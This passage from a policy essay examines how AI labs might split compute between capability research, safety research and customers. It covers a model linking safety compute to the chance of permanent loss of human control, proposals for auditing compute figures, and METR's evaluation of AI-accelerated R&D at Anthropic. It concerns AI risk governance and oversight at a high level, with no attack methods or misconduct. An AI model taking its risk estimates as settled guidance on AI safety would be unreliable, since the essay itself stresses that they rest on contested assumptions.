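Half of the learning, such as what a lab finds out by studying models already in use, needs no dedicated chips. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

This knowledge reduces the danger in every later month:

monthly danger = (danger from running the model + danger from improving it) × e^(−knowledge)

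chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total danger)

At full speed, the monthly dangers add up to 1.39, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI.

Gan then imagines a regulator who wants to reduce this chance while limiting the burden on everyone. The regulator allows no capability to be delayed by more than 12 months, because a rival might overtake the lab. Customers may lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. That value is also proportional to the square root of compute, so if only customers give up compute, and do so at a constant rate, they keep 45% × (1 − 0.115)², or 35.2%, of the compute, and safety research gets 14.8%.

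| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, steady shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers pay, mostly early | 50% | From over a third down to 5% | The rest | 51% |

Customers lose no more under the early version than under the steady one. The early version works better because knowledge gained at the start protects people for the whole period, and because customers lose less when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the early version reduces it to 14%. The total danger falls by just under half in both cases.

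Under these rules, AI advances as fast as it would have otherwise. The whole improvement comes from safety research, which takes compute from customers. At the start of the early version, customers keep less than 17% of the compute, down from 45%. A safety-compute pledge could therefore take chips away from customers such as hospitals while capability research continued as before. Gan's model doesn't distinguish between customers, but a lab could. A beneficial-use pledge might be most valuable as a promise about which customers would lose access last.

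The lab should take compute from capability research too if those chips would be of little use to customers later. If the lab can switch the chips to customers as soon as the dangerous period ends, each month of delay keeps customers waiting for a large increase in compute, so taking compute from them now is the smaller loss. If the chips are suited only to training, customers lose much less from delay. The break-even point is where customers would get 63.5% of the compute afterwards. At the modest sacrifice in the table, the choice hardly matters, because cutting capability research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point.

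It matters more when customers can give up more. If they may lose up to 69% of the value of their services, the best rule Gan found without research cuts leaves a 30% chance of catastrophe. Adding research cuts lowers that to 21% if customers can use the freed chips afterwards, and to 14.5% if they can't.

The answer also changes if capability research already takes more than 64% of compute. Cutting research then causes less delay, and extra safety compute should come from capability research whatever happens to the chips later. Gan finds in Anthropic's stock-market filing that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73% for everything else. On those figures, Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research, but the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability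 research's share could be below 64%.

### How far to trust the model

Gan's model takes two inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which published Larsen and Dean's proposal. One is the 75%, and the other is a judgement that a safer approach would reduce it to 40%. Gan treats that approach as a 12-month pause at the start, and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause produces 40% in the model. This setting makes safety research quite effective, and the fall from 75% to 51% depends heavily on it. Giving safety researchers more chips would achieve much less if they learned much less from the same number of chips.

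Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, that research on weaker models stays just as useful for stronger ones, and that the regulator can see and enforce how the lab uses its compute. The model leaves out engineered pandemics and cyberattacks. It is therefore better for comparing ways to pay for safety research than for predicting how dangerous AI will be.

Gan's model favours spending compute early, while OpenAI's Superalignment plan would have needed most of its compute in the later years. But the model assumes that safety researchers can make good use of the compute straight away, and Jan Leike thought in 2023 that no alignment method was ready to run at scale. A lab could compromise by pledging a fixed share of its compute every year from the start, which would at least stop it from postponing the whole commitment.

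Gan also finds that a lab usually shouldn't wait to learn more about safety research before committing to a share. In ten of the 13 versions of the technology that Gan tried, a fixed share chosen in advance came within 0.3 percentage points of the best fixed share chosen with full knowledge. In the other three, safety research also made models more capable, and the difference could be several points. This gives labs and regulators another reason to settle what counts as safety research before they agree on a percentage.

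### Checking the numbers

These shares don't mean much until someone sorts a lab's compute into categories. Outsiders can detect and count large amounts of compute, and a cloud provider can usually tell training from inference. Gan notes that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, because the same experiment can serve both.

Larsen and Dean suggest that a lab publish its figures every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The lab would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as not improving capabilities, so that outsiders could judge the classification. The figures would first go in the safety framework that California law already requires, and later in financial disclosures or other reports where misreporting carries real liability. Larsen and Dean expect this to make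 chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully.

They don't think basic auditing would be enough once companies had a lot to gain from misreporting, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Small promises may therefore be harder to verify than large ones. If the 6% means six percentage points of a lab's compute, an auditor could easily confirm a cut in capability research from 66% to 20%, but not a rise in safety research from 4% to 6%.

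A beneficial-use pledge that reserved a share of compute for public health agencies and universities would be easier to check. The recipients could add up what they received, and the auditor would need to confirm only the lab's total compute. The pledge should also require the reserved compute to come from capability research. Otherwise, the lab could take it from hospitals that pay for its services.

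### How far Anthropic has gone alone

Anthropic is a good test of voluntary action because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for slowing down. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. By November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's second essay.

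Those three steps don't include a share of compute. When Anthropic published its compute figures in September, it said it would expect them to shift if labs coordinated on pacing. This implies that it did not plan a large shift on its own, and Amodei has never claimed otherwise. He thinks halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, and argues that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practices.

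Anthropic's research seems to have sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

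The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including other labs' models lowers it to 1.4 times. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers speed up.

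The speed-up also matters for Anthropic's own rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her and argues that Congress should subpoena the company to see the full evidence.

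Anthropic's example shows that a lab can sincerely want a slower race, give evaluators access, and still go faster. This doesn't mean Anthropic broke a promise, since Amodei had called for labs to slow down together. Few companies would let outsiders examine such sensitive data, and fewer would let them publish an unwelcome conclusion. But while this access makes a change in compute easier to verify, it doesn't require the lab to make one.

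Researchers disagree about how much of the acceleration came from compute, and the answer affects whether a cap would work. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments too. He uses this formula:

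software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If labour, including work done by AI, doubles while compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46. If the lab also doubles its R&D compute so that it can test the extra ideas, progress doubles. After allowing for such increases in compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. One could object that the lab bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more useful, so some of the resulting acceleration should also be attributed to AI.

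Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of what a cap on compute for capability research could do. Cutting that research from 66% of total compute to 20% would slow software progress by about 42% if labour stayed the same. The slowdown would probably be larger, because the AI systems that do much of the research would also have to run on the capped compute.

### Competition and the case for law

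No lab would welcome such a slowdown while its rivals carried on. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions, and that they have to keep offering better models to justify those valuations. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years, and investors will want a return.

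In Gan's model, cutting capability research from 50% of compute to 20% delays the end of the 18-month period by about five and a half months. A lab with a rival three months behind would therefore lose its lead, and the public would then depend on the rival's safeguards. The lab could serve more customers in the meantime, and Anthropic says demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. That might make a moderate cut acceptable, but it would not reassure a manager who expects the best model to win most of the market.

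Labs could pledge to cut capability research on the condition that their main rivals do the same. Larsen and Dean think verified accounts would make this easier, since each lab could trust that the others were slowing down. But every lab could wait for the others to go first, and a single refusal could keep the agreement from starting.

A law would apply to all the labs in a country, so none would have to rely on its rivals' good intentions. Experience in other industries also suggests that self-regulation works better when a regulator backs it. The White House Accord provides for outside audits, but it is voluntary and does not set a share of compute. In his second essay, Amodei outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and regulate the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

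The difficulty is agreeing on what such a law would contain. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice, which lets its opponents attack things its supporters don't want. He still expects governments to try it before long, perhaps after more incidents, and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one. If labs had already published and tested accounts voluntarily, legislators could copy a method that worked.

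Politics may be a bigger obstacle for now. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and said he would not slow the technology down. An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese labs, so Amodei wants an international agreement as well.

Even a well-enforced cap would not determine who gets the compute it frees. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project has proposed a minimum share for customers, but a lab could meet that minimum by serving advertisers. With much more capacity to sell, labs would probably have to lower their prices, and governments could then buy some of that capacity for hospitals, universities and the people preparing for the next pandemic.
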